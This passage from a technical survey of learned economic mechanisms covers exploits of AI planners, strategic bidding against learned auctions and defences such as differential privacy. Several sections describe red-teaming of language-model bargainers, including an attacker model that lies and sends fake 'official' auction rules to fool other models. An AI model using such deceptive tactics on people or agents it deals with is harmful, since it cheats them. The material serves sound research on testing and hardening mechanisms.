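Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that a trained participant might disrupt mechanisms such as the one in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). In that paper's game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a planner divides it among the players. If the planner always divides it equally, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, and people contribute less and less.

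Koster and colleagues recorded people playing this game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They used reinforcement learning to train a planner to win these simulated players' votes, tested it on new people, and repeated the process with the additional data. In the final experiments, people tried the learned rule and a rival rule and then voted for one. The learned rule won:

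- 66.2 per cent of votes against equal division
- 60.8 per cent against paying every player 1.6 times what they contributed
- 54.5 per cent against paying in proportion to the share of their coins that each player contributed
- 63.3 per cent against human referees who had practised for about an hour

These votes measure how much people liked the rule after ten rounds. The players earned real money, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses but little time to find any. None of these experiments trained a player to exploit the learned rule. Koster and colleagues did train simulated players to maximise their own earnings, but used them to train a rival planner. That planner paid mainly the three poorer players, so the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. In a vote, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human players.

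Since then, nobody appears to have published an attempt to train an exploiter against the learned rule. The planner's training offers limited protection because its simulated players imitate people who played under earlier rules. If a trick works only under the new rule, those people had no reason to use it, so the imitations are unlikely to use it either.

#### What a player could gain by hiding wealth

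The third rule in the list was the strongest rival, and the learned rule broadly follows the same principle. It divides the fund in proportion to each player's contribution divided by their endowment, which is the number of coins they received that round:

payoutᵢ = 1.6 · C · (cᵢ/eᵢ) / P

Here cᵢ is player i's contribution, eᵢ is their endowment, C is the sum of all contributions, and P is the sum of the four ratios cⱼ/eⱼ. Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the three poorer players contribute everything. If the richest player does too, the fund grows from 16 to 25.6 and everyone receives 6.4. The table shows what happens if the richest player contributes less, or if they lie about having 10 coins in a version where players report their own endowments. Totals include any coins the player keeps.

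| Richest player declares | Contributes | Richest player's total | Each other player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.24 | 5.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.40 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 11.20 | 3.20 |

A player who declares 5 coins and contributes 10 seems to have given twice what they own, and receives 10.24. The planner could easily catch this lie by rejecting contributions larger than the declared endowment. But a player who declares 2 coins, contributes 2 and hides the other 8 passes that check and ends up with 11.20, the highest total in the table. A tester who tried only the first lie might add the check and wrongly conclude that the rule was safe.

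In the real experiment, nobody could lie in this way, because the experimenters assigned the endowments and the planner knew them. A government that used such a rule would depend much more on people's reports of their own wealth.

The table also shows a problem that arises without lying. A truthful richest player does best by contributing nothing, which gives them 10 coins and halves what the others receive. In the experiments, the poorer players' contributions under this rule increased over time, but the richest players' did not.

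#### How to attack the learned rule

Players in the experiment can't misreport their endowments, so they can exploit the rule only through their contributions. The learned planner has no memory, so it divides the fund based only on the current round. Contributions are whole coins, so endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 allow only 11 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 297 combinations, and even four endowments of 10 allow only 14,641. A tester can run the frozen rule on all of them and find each player's best contribution without training anything. The learned rule pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their endowment, and this test would show whether contributing just over half pays better than contributing everything.

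Reinforcement learning becomes useful when players influence one another from round to round. An exploiter might contribute generously at first to encourage the others, then hold back in the last few rounds. Because the designer's goal here is to win votes, a saboteur could contribute nothing so that the others have a bad experience under the rule and vote against it. The vote itself was harder to manipulate because players always improved their chances of getting the rule they preferred by voting for it. For example, if three of the four players voted for a rule, the group played it again with a probability of 75 per cent.

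### Attacks on players instead of rules

Researchers have more experience of training attackers against a frozen player than against a frozen mechanism. Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2020, in simulated sports between two robots (recounted in Czempin and Gleave). The victims had learned by playing against copies of themselves, and an adversary needed only 3 per cent as much training to beat them. In one game, where the adversary had to stop the victim from getting past, it fell over and curled into a ball, and the victim lost its balance. Training the victim against this adversary stopped the attack, but the victim then did worse against normal opponents, and a newly trained adversary beat it again.

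In a later and more striking case, a team that included Gleave trained an adversary that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. Follow-up research in 2024 tested several defences for Go programs. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. After a mechanism is repaired, the tester therefore has to freeze it and train new attackers from scratch, because blocking the old exploit doesn't show that the mechanism can withstand new ones.

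Recent attacks target language models that bargain or bid. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model was trained with reinforcement learning to exploit a much larger frozen model in a bargaining game. After about 50 training steps, it was earning more than the larger model, and it sometimes lied about which player had the stronger hand. The same training did not teach it to exploit models that had learned to reciprocate cooperation and punish selfishness. It learned to cooperate with them instead, because cooperation earned it the most.

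*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) searches for better instructions to give the attacking model, without changing the model's weights. A program writes variations of the instructions, plays several games with each, and keeps the versions that earn the attacker the most. The method doesn't need a list of known attacks or a judge to decide whether a message is deceptive.

In one game, two players split 100 units. Each has costs of 30, so together they earn 40 if they agree, and either can walk away with nothing. Before the search, the attacker earned between 20 and 22 against six target models. Afterwards it earned between 39 and 65. GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 on average because it accepted 5 units when it could have refused. GPT-5.2 did best, holding the attacker to an average of 39. But the two players' average earnings imply that GPT-5.2 agreed to a deal in 13 of the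 20 games and lost about 20 in each of them. A tester who looked only at the attacker's average would miss these losses.

The attacker often won by inventing rules. In a first-price auction, it sent the other bidder an official-looking notice that any bid above 3 would count as zero. The auction's real rules were hand-written and worked as intended, so this is evidence about how gullible the bidders were rather than about learned mechanisms. Such deception still matters for a mechanism whose participants use language models to act for them. If participants can exchange messages, a realistic test has to let the attacker send messages too.

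Wang and colleagues then gave each target model its most damaging games, asked it to write a short list of lessons, and added the lessons to its instructions. GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 to gaining 7 on average. The main test used the same attacker as before, a kind of test that adversarial policies have shown to be too easy. Wang and colleagues say early results against newly optimised attackers were also good in most cases, but some targets needed further rounds of attack and repair.

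### Training the planner against stronger participants

A designer can try to remove exploits by training the planner against better opponents. But Tacchetti and colleagues point out that if the planner and participants learn at similar speeds, the planner is always adapting to behaviour that the participants have already abandoned. Nested loops avoid this. In the inner loop, participants adapt quickly to a fixed rule. In the slower outer loop, the planner adjusts the rule based on the behaviour those participants settled on, and then new participants start the inner loop again. Tacchetti and colleagues report that one planner trained this way increased contributions to a common fund among simulated players and then among real people.

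The AI Economist updates its planner and workers at the same time instead of in nested loops, and uses several measures to keep the training stable. In the 2020 version, workers first learn without taxes. The program then introduces taxes with a maximum rate of 10 per cent and gradually raises the limit to 100 per cent. It also rewards the planner for varying its rates at random, so that workers experience many different taxes before the planner settles on one.

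Nested loops expose the planner to participants' responses, but a single group of participants may all settle on similar behaviour. Czempin and Gleave therefore trained each program against a population of opponents with different random starting points. In Laser Tag they used between 20 and 80 opponents, and attackers generally needed more training to beat programs that had faced larger populations. Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as training one program against itself for the same number of steps. In Simple Push, using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. Czempin and Gleave measured how long an attacker needs to train, so their results show that larger populations can delay exploitation but don't guarantee that they prevent it. Different starting points alone would give a tax planner too narrow a range of opponents, so the designer should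 also vary what workers want, how much they know and whether they cooperate.

### Training for the worst stable response

Even well-trained participants can settle in more than one way. Suppose that under rule A, two workers have no reason to change what they do if both work hard, and also none if both do little. Welfare is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. Under rule B, welfare is always 8. If the simulated workers happen to work hard under rule A, the planner will choose it, although real workers might not. Zhao and colleagues instead judge each rule by its worst stable result, and so would choose B. Their planner solves

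max over x₀ of min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x)

where x₀ is the planner's policy, u₀ is the designer's payoff, and X(x₀) is the set of ways in which participants might respond.

For X, Zhao and colleagues use coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint behaviour in which no participant could gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carry on as before. They also include patterns in which a participant could gain up to ε this way, to allow for imperfect participants. A larger ε lets the simulated participants sacrifice more of their own payoff to hurt the designer.

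#### Where no-regret dynamics come in

Finding the worst equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that it becomes feasible, approximately, in smooth games. If C is the total cost to all participants and cᵢ is the cost to participant i, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth when, for any two patterns of behaviour x and x*,

Σᵢ cᵢ(x*ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(x*) + μC(x)

On the left, each participant in turn switches to their part of x* while the others continue with x. The condition limits how badly these separate switches can turn out. It gives a bound, ρ = λ/(1 − μ), on how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best joint behaviour.

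The proof relies on no-regret dynamics, in which every simulated participant uses a learning algorithm that does nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. When all participants learn this way, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues change the payoffs so that participants also learn to hurt the designer, and show that this finds an equilibrium whose harm is within a factor of about ρ of the worst. In a standard traffic model, where delays rise linearly with the number of drivers, the method is guaranteed to find at least 40 per cent of the worst possible harm, so it can understate the harm by more than half even where the theorem applies.

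The theorem assumes that the game has a compact description, that the program can calculate expected payoffs quickly, and that the planner commits to a policy and doesn't react to participants. The designer must also know roughly what participants' goals are. Zhao and colleagues show that a large enough ε covers participants whose payoffs differ slightly from the designer's estimates, who make small mistakes, or who plan further ahead than expected.

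The program for the experiments departs from the theorem, because no-regret learning is too slow for large simulations. It uses standard reinforcement learning instead, and gives each participant the payoff

ûᵢ = (λᵢuᵢ − u₀)/(1 + λᵢ)

This λᵢ is a weight, unrelated to the λ in the definition of smoothness. The participant acts selfishly when λᵢ is high and as a saboteur when it is low. The program adjusts λᵢ to keep the participant's regret, meaning the most it could gain by acting differently, near ε. As printed, the update seems to have the wrong sign, since it lowers λᵢ when regret is too high, so anyone reusing the method should check the published code. The paper's main text doesn't prove that the simulated economy is smooth, so only experiments support the tax results.

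#### The results

In the clearest test of sabotage, Zhao and colleagues used an abstract game with four players, one of whom is the planner, and tested planners against participants with the reward rᵢ − Q·r₀. A planner with ordinary training scored 104 against ordinary participants but −232 against saboteurs with Q = 1. The robust planner with ε = 50 scored 221 against ordinary participants and −53 against the saboteurs, about as good as the −47 scored by a planner trained specifically to face them. These averages come from the best 10 of 20 training runs and are uncertain (221 ± 81, for example).

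Zhao and colleagues tested taxes in the AI Economist's simulation by changing the workers after training. During training, the workers' risk aversion η was 0.23. The table shows welfare, measured as equality multiplied by productivity. Its last row gives the best result from any tax they tried, including taxes set by planners trained on that column's workers.

| Tax | Workers as in training | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | More random workers | Far more random workers |
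|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |
| Best of all | 386 | 683 | 543 | 189 | 270 | 135 |

The ordinary AI Economist performs poorly when workers are more risk-averse than in training. At η = 0.27, its welfare is 35 per cent below the best result and lower than with no taxes. The robust planner corrects most of this weakness and loses only about 3 per cent of welfare with workers like those in training.

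Zhao and colleagues claim more than this, writing that their planner is within the margin of error of the best result for every type of worker and always equals or beats the standard taxes. Their own figures contradict both claims. At η = 0.27, the Saez tax scores 189 with a standard error of 1, and the robust planner scores 164 with a standard error of 9. The robust planner and the Saez tax each fall 13 per cent below the best result for the type of worker on which they do worst. The 15 per cent improvement in welfare claimed in the abstract matches the robust planner's advantage over having no taxes, with the workers it was trained on.

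On this evidence, robust training makes a learned tax about as reliable as a formula an economist wrote in 2001. The tests change only workers' attitudes to risk and how randomly they act, not whether they look for loopholes. Zhao and colleagues did not try their saboteurs on the tax planner. Someone could run that experiment in the same simulation by freezing the robust planner and training workers against it with several values of Q.

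## Protecting the data a mechanism learns from

A tester can freeze a mechanism before attacking it, but a designer who puts one into use will often retrain it on participants' past behavior. Ana's low bid in the earlier weekly auctions showed that a participant can then gain by lying to lower later prices, even if every round is strategyproof.

Suppose a seller offers one item per round to the same buyer, whose valuation each round is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer submits a bid and gets the item at the posted price if the bid is at least that high. After a trial period, the seller posts the price that would have earned the most from the bids so far. If the buyer bids their true valuation, the seller posts 0.5, the best price in the earlier one-bidder example. If the buyer always bids half their valuation, the bids range from 0 to 0.5. A price p then sells with probability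 1 − 2p, and its average revenue, p(1 − 2p), is highest at 0.25. The buyer still wins whenever their valuation is at least 0.5, but pays half as much.

| Buyer bids | Price the seller learns | Revenue per round | Buyer's surplus per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full valuation | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Half the valuation | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| A tenth of the valuation | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.350 |

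A tester who froze the final rule and measured regret would find none, because nobody gains by lying once the price is fixed. The seller's records wouldn't reveal the problem either, since 0.25 is the best price for the recorded bids. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, add that a better learning algorithm makes the problem worse. If a buyer refuses every price above some tiny amount, a seller who learns quickly reaches that amount sooner. They also cite evidence that advertisers in search auctions bid strategically, at the seller's expense. Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, call the problem strategic overfitting.

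### Training a bidder against the seller's learning algorithm

Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, trained a bidder to manipulate learned auctions in this way. Their seller first holds ordinary second-price auctions, then trains an auction network on the bids and uses it from then on. One bidder multiplies every valuation by a number λ before bidding, and the others are truthful. To find a good λ, the program repeats four steps:

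1. Draw several values of λ from a normal distribution with mean μ.
2. Train the seller's network on the bids that each λ produces.
3. Calculate the bidder's utility under the trained network, using their true valuations.
4. Move μ towards the values of λ that earned the most.

The bidder only needs to know what it pays, not how the seller's algorithm works. Nedelec and colleagues attacked RegretNet and MyersonNet, a single-item network that is strategyproof whatever its weights. The table gives results before and after the manipulation. For comparison, it also gives the revenue of a second-price auction with truthful bidders and no minimum price.

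| Seller's network | Bidders, items | Valuations | Bidder's utility | Seller's revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyersonNet | 2, 1 | Uniform | 0.083 → 0.169 | 0.417 → 0.304 | 0.33 |
| MyersonNet | 3, 1 | Uniform | 0.057 → 0.100 | 0.530 → 0.460 | 0.50 |
| MyersonNet | 4, 1 | Uniform | 0.040 → 0.064 | 0.612 → 0.570 | 0.60 |
| RegretNet | 2, 2 | Uniform | 0.149 → 0.306 | 0.882 → 0.696 | 0.666 |
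| RegretNet | 3, 2 | Uniform | 0.096 → 0.148 | 1.034 → 0.985 | 1.000 |
| RegretNet | 2, 2 | Exponential | 0.504 → 0.574 | 1.481 → 1.443 | 1.000 |
| RegretNet | 3, 2 | Exponential | 0.249 → 0.294 | 1.804 → 1.801 | 1.666 |

In four of the five auctions with uniform valuations, one manipulative bidder pushed revenue below that of the second-price auction, which requires no learning. With exponential valuations, the seller lost little. The paper's introduction reports a 54 per cent gain for the bidder with two bidders and two items, but its results give that figure for three bidders and a gain of over 100 per cent for two.

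A more elaborate strategy, which shapes the bids for low valuations so that the seller has no reason to refuse them, worked even better against MyersonNet. With two bidders, it raised the manipulator's utility to 0.181 and increased revenue from 0.304 under the simple multiplier to 0.368. A larger gain for the bidder therefore need not mean a larger loss for the seller.

These utilities count only the auctions after training, but lying also lowers the bidder's utility before training. With two bidders, one item and an exactly optimal auction in place of MyersonNet, Nedelec and colleagues find that the best multiplier is close to zero. The bidder's minimum price falls to almost nothing, and they win whenever their own valuation is above 0.5 and the rival's is below 0.5. This earns them 0.1875 per auction, compared with 0.083 for bidding truthfully. However, in the second-price auctions used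 to collect the data, bids near zero win nothing, while truthful bids would have earned 0.167 per auction. Lying is therefore profitable only if the seller then uses the learned rule for at least 1.6 times as many auctions as it took to collect the data.

A real bidder would also find the search difficult. For RegretNet, the program retrained the seller's network about 50 times. A bidder would have to wait for a platform to retrain that often, or simulate the platform's training independently.

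Nedelec and colleagues end with a definition of what a seller should want. A learning algorithm M is ε adversarially robust for a class of valuation distributions if, for every distribution F in the class and every attack β*,

R(M(F, β*), β*) ≥ R(M(F, truth), truth) − ε

where R is revenue, and M(F, β*) is the auction that the algorithm produces from bids made with strategy β*. For RegretNet with two bidders and uniform valuations, ε would have to be at least 0.882 − 0.696 = 0.186.

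The definition needs two additions before a tester can use it. First, β* should range only over strategies that profit the bidder, because "every attack" literally includes bidding zero and getting nothing, and no auction can keep its revenue when a bidder does that. Second, the tester has to report the revenue from truthful bids as well, because a seller who ignores the data and always posts the same price also passes with ε = 0.

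### Keeping a bidder's bids away from their own price

The most direct defence is never to set a bidder's price from their own bids. This happens automatically when a new buyer arrives every round, and Amin and colleagues note that the setting is then strategyproof. Democratic AI had similar protection because its planner learned from one group of people and then set rules for another, so the first group had no stake in the final rule. A government that retrained a tax planner on data from its own citizens would lose that protection.

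When bidders return, the seller can calculate each bidder's reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept from that bidder) from the other bidders' bids. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) describes a 2017 policy by Kanoria and Nazerzadeh that does this. The policy's revenue can come arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed auction, even when bidders care about the future as much as the seller does. But the policy assumes that all bidders' valuations come from the same distribution.

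Nedelec and colleagues object that learned reserve prices matter most when one buyer dominates, which is when the other buyers' bids reveal little about what that buyer would pay. If the dominant buyer's valuation is uniform between 0 and 10 and everyone else's is uniform between 0 and 1, a reserve learned from the others' bids would be 0.5. When only the dominant buyer is interested, that reserve earns 0.475 on average, while a reserve of 5 would earn 2.5.

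### Many bidders

A bidder who supplies only a small share of the data can't move the price far. In the opening example, suppose the buyer who halves their bids supplies a share s of all bids, and truthful buyers with the same distribution of valuations supply the rest. The best price for the combined bids is 0.5/(1 + s). With a share of 1 per cent, the price falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. If the buyer keeps halving their bids, they win only when the item is worth at least 0.99 to them, so by lying they lose nearly everything they used to gain.

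In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, Deng, Lavi and colleagues bound how far a learned price falls in the general case, when someone changes m of the N bids it was learned from. The drop depends on the share of bids under common control. A company that bids for half of the advertisers could bring the price in the example down to 0.33.

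### Impatient bidders and slow updates

If the same buyer comes every round, the seller has to rely on the buyer's impatience. Amin and colleagues model this impatience by discounting later rounds in the buyer's total by a factor γ per round. They compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from a truthful buyer, and call the difference strategic regret. "Shortfall" is a clearer name, because the difference is a loss to the seller, not a bidder's gain from misreporting.

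They prove that any pricing algorithm has a worst-case shortfall at least on the order of 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each round. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, this sum equals the number of rounds T, and the seller loses a fixed fraction of revenue however long the learning lasts.

With an impatient buyer whose valuation v never changes, a very simple algorithm works. The seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a factor slightly below 1 after every refusal. To get a low price, the buyer has to turn down many early offers, and an impatient buyer won't wait that long. The shortfall is at most

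√T · (4v·H + 2v·log(1/v)) + v

where H is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … above. For a valuation of 0.5 and a million rounds, this guarantees about 96 per cent of the possible revenue if γ is 0.9, but only 60 per cent if γ is 0.99.

Even 0.99 is a strong assumption in online advertising. It means a purchase loses half its value to the buyer after 69 auctions, which takes about ten minutes for an advertiser who enters 10,000 auctions a day. Amin and colleagues defend the assumption with examples such as film advertisements, which are worth little long after the film's release, but such values fall over days. Nedelec and colleagues call the difference in patience between seller and bidders artificial, though they accept that the theory needs it.

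For valuations that vary from round to round, Amin and colleagues separate learning from selling. In each phase, the seller first tries every price on a list, then charges the most profitable one until the phase ends. Once that price is set, the buyer has no reason to lie, because lying won't change any later price. Lying during the trial rounds can benefit the buyer, but it means missing good purchases, and more trial rounds increase that loss.

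Golrezaei and colleagues extend this approach to second-price auctions in which each bidder's valuation depends on features of the item, such as which web page an advertisement will appear on. Their policy has two protections:

- The seller updates the reserve prices only at the start of each episode, and each episode is twice as long as the one before. A lie therefore takes longer and longer to pay off.
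- The seller learns only from who won and not from the bids. A lone bidder with a valuation of 0.8 who faces a reserve of 0.5 teaches the seller nothing by bidding 0.6, because they win either way. To look like a poorer customer, they have to bid below 0.5 and give up a gain of 0.3.

If the seller knows how the unexplained part of valuations varies, the shortfall grows only with powers of log T, which is eventually much slower than √T. But the part due to strategic bidders grows with log²T / log²(1/γ). For γ = 0.99 and a million rounds, that ratio is about 1.9 million, more than the number of rounds. Unless the constant that the formula leaves out is very small, the guarantee gives no useful bound until the auctions have run for much longer.

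### Limiting one bidder's influence with noise

Differential privacy is a property that statisticians use to protect people in a data set. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.01 and a negligible δ, changing one entry makes any result at most about 1 per cent more likely. When the entries are bids and the result is a price, this also limits what a bidder can achieve by lying.

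Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, build a pricing algorithm on this idea. On each of T days, the seller sets a price between 0 and 1 from the earlier bids, and one bidder arrives with a valuation in the same range. No bidder comes on more than τ days, and bidders see only the results of their own visits. The seller commits to the algorithm in advance, and bidders respond with strategies that are best for them over all their visits. The theorem is that for any α > 0, some algorithm has a shortfall of at most a constant times αT, compared with the best fixed price for the true valuations, provided that

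T ≥ τ/α⁴, up to a constant and logarithmic factors

For impatient bidders, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of τ, and they may come as often as they like.

The proof compares what a lie costs today with what it can gain later:

1. With probability α, the seller picks the price at random from the multiples of α. This price sometimes falls between the bid and the valuation, so a bid more than 2α away from the valuation costs the bidder at least α³/2 on average.
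2. On other days, the seller picks the price with the highest total revenue on past bids, after adding random noise to the totals. The noise keeps the bidder's future gain from any lie below 2ετ.
3. The seller adds enough noise to make 2ετ equal to α³/2. Nobody then gains by bidding more than 2α away from their valuation.

Huang and colleagues add noise to totals for blocks of days, then combine the blocks to get each running total. The total for the first 14 days, for example, combines the blocks for days 1 to 8, 9 to 12, and 13 to 14. Each bid enters only a few blocks, so this method needs much less noise than adding fresh noise to every day's running total, which would obscure the data.

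Privacy alone would not justify the second step, because today's bid changes tomorrow's price and the bidder may then bid differently, so the two data sets soon differ in more than one entry. Huang and colleagues prove that the noisy totals hide today's bid from everything that happens later, including the bidder's own reactions. This guarantee fails if other bidders can watch today's sale, for example because the platform publishes winning bids, since they could then react to it directly.

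The guarantee also needs a lot of data. If each bidder takes part at most 100 times and α = 0.1, the seller needs about a million rounds before counting the omitted factors, and bids may still be off by 0.2. For α = 0.01, the seller needs 10 billion rounds. With n bidders per round, Huang and colleagues require at least about √n/α³ identical copies of the item. For 10,000 bidders and α = 0.1, that is 100,000 copies, or ten per bidder, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary auction of one advertising slot.

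Abernethy and colleagues extend similar ideas from a single reserve price for everyone to approximately revenue-optimal auctions that still encourage truthful bids. But these guarantees don't cover a network like RegretNet retrained on its own logs. For such networks, Nedelec and colleagues only suggest adding a robustness constraint to the training loss.

A designer can test whether a large bidder would gain by lowering the bids the network learns from. The designer multiplies that bidder's logged bids by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in turn, retrains the network each time, and calculates the bidder's utility and the seller's revenue. If the bidder gains, the designer can cap each bidder's share of the training data, retrain less often, or learn only from who won, and then repeat the test.

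Sellers can also manipulate bidders who learn. Nedelec and colleagues cite research in which a seller who changes the auction over time takes all the gains from trade when bidders use standard learning algorithms. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for bidding algorithms that a seller can't exploit this way.

### Data that are wrong without intent

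Training data can also mislead a designer when nobody is lying. Bids may contain errors, or the bidders who use the mechanism may differ from those in the data. The usual measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov distance d, which is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the two distributions' shares of valuations below the threshold.

If a seller faces one buyer and valuations lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong distribution makes the seller misjudge the chance of a sale at any price by at most d, and therefore revenue by at most d. The seller may overestimate revenue at the price they choose and underestimate it at the best price, so they lose at most 2d. If 2 per cent of the bids in a large sample are wrong, d is at most about 0.02, and the seller loses at most about 0.04 per round.

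*Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis, 2019) proves that Myerson's single-item auction with several bidders, when designed for one distribution, stays nearly optimal for every distribution close to it. *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions* (Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows an adversary to corrupt some of the samples, and gives algorithms whose revenue is nearly optimal for all true distributions within a given distance of the corrupted one.

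When valuations have no fixed maximum, a few false bids can ruin the learned price. If one bid in a thousand is a typing error of 10,000, the price that earns the most on the recorded bids can be 10,000, and nobody will buy. Guo and colleagues therefore prove their bounds for two standard classes of distribution that limit how common very high valuations can be.

These results offer little protection when participants misreport heavily. Halving every bid in the opening example creates a distance d of 0.5, so the 2d bound allows a loss of 1, which is more than the seller could earn.

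When a mechanism sells several items, its designer can also be right about the valuations of each item but wrong about how they are correlated. Suppose a buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller offers both together for 3. If the buyer always values one item at 1 and the other at 2, the offer always sells, earning 3. If the two valuations are independent, it earns 2.25 on average, and if they are always equal, it earns 1.5 on average. Data on each item separately would look the same in all three cases.

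A designer who distrusts the data can instead choose the mechanism with the best worst case over a set of possible distributions. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) warn in *Robust Robustness* that such guarantees often fail just outside the set. Suppose a seller is sure that the buyer's valuation is either 0.6 or 0.8. A price of 0.6 guarantees revenue of 0.6, but if the valuation is actually 0.599, revenue is zero. Kolmogorov distance doesn't help here, because the distance between "always 0.6" and "always 0.599" is 1, the largest possible.

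Ball and Kattwinkel show that many designs in the literature have this weakness because they fit an extreme worst case too closely. Some common sets of distributions give reliable guarantees, and a designer can repair any other set by enlarging it slightly. In the example, a price of 0.59 gives up very little revenue and still produces a sale when the valuation is just below 0.6.

The designer also has to decide what "worst case" means. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) compares three aims for a seller who knows only the average valuation: the highest worst-case revenue, the smallest worst-case shortfall from what a fully informed seller would earn, and the highest worst-case share of that amount. A mechanism that is best for one aim can do badly on another. The revenue mechanism reaches at most 58 per cent of the best possible score on its weakest aim, the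 shortfall mechanism at most 44 per cent, and the share mechanism at most 68 per cent.

### Parallels in other kinds of machine learning

Data poisoning, such as planting altered images in a classifier's training set, is a partial parallel to these lies, although Tacchetti and colleagues claim that there is no direct parallel in computer vision or language models.

Demand forecasting at the clothing company Zara is a closer match, because shop managers, like bidders, supply the training data in the normal course of their work and benefit from the result. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, describe how Zara decides what to ship to each shop partly from the managers' forecasts. Managers earn more when their own shop sells more, and there is evidence that they have distorted their forecasts when a popular item was scarce.

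Researchers have designed learning rules that remove this motive. Suppose three people each want a common forecast to be as close as possible to their own figure, and the figures are 10, 20 and 60. If the rule takes the mean, the forecast is 30, and the third person can raise it to 50 by reporting 120. If the rule takes the median, the forecast is 20. The third person can't raise it by reporting a higher figure, and reporting a figure below 20 would move it further from 60.

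This protection reduces accuracy. When each person supplies several data points, the best deterministic strategyproof rule for choosing a single number can have up to three times the smallest possible error. Balkanski and Zhu let the designer add an independent estimate, which the rule counts like extra reports. In one version, the error is at most twice the minimum if the estimate is right and five times if it is wrong.

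Similarly, developers train language models partly on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. An and Du explain that this training can amount to a voting rule, the Borda count. With three answers, each annotator in effect gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.

Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely put A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. Their dishonest rankings change what the model learns, just as a bidder's low bid does. An and Du list resistance to strategic manipulation as an open problem for such systems.

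The claim therefore doesn't hold for language models, and it holds only partly for vision. If a labeller calls a photograph of a cat a dog, someone else can look at the picture and correct the label. Nobody can check a bid or a preference this way, because only the participant knows the true answer. Inspecting the data won't reliably find the lies, so a designer has to make lying unprofitable or limit how much one participant's reports can change the mechanism.

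## Building mechanisms in which lying cannot pay

A designer can make lying unprofitable by offering each bidder a menu that the bidder's own report can't change. The menu lists outcomes with prices, and always includes the option to get nothing and pay nothing. The bidder reports a valuation, and the program picks the option with the highest reported value minus price. A lie can only make the program pick a different option from the same menu, and the truth already gets the bidder their favourite, so the auction is strategyproof. It is also individually rational, because a truthful bidder never pays more than the outcome is worth to them. In the earlier one-bidder example, lying was profitable only because the price rose with the bid.

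Every strategyproof auction can be described as a set of such menus. Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GEMNET*, credit this result to the economist Peter Hammond (1979). When the other bids are fixed, each report a bidder could make leads to an outcome and a price, and together these form the bidder's menu. If telling the truth is always best, the bidder always gets their favourite option from this menu. In a second-price auction, the bidder either gets the painting and pays the highest rival bid, or gets nothing and pays nothing.

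### One bidder and two items

Suppose one bidder's valuations for two items are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The menu that earns the seller the most offers either item for 2/3 and the pair for about 0.862. A bidder who values the items at 0.8 and 0.5 has these options:

| Option | Value | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First item | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
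| Second item | 0.5 | 0.667 | −0.167 |
| Both items | 1.3 | 0.862 | 0.438 |

The bidder gets both items. If they claimed the second item was worth only 0.1 to them, they would get the first item alone and gain 0.133 instead of 0.438. They cannot get the pair for less than 0.862, whatever they report.

This menu earns about 0.549 on average. Selling each item separately at its best price of 0.5 would earn 0.5, and selling only the pair, at its best price of about 0.816, would earn 0.544.

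RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns such a menu from sampled valuations. Option k consists of a price βₖ and a list αₖ of the probabilities of getting each item. A bidder who reports b gets the utility

u(b) = max(0, max over k of αₖ·b − βₖ)

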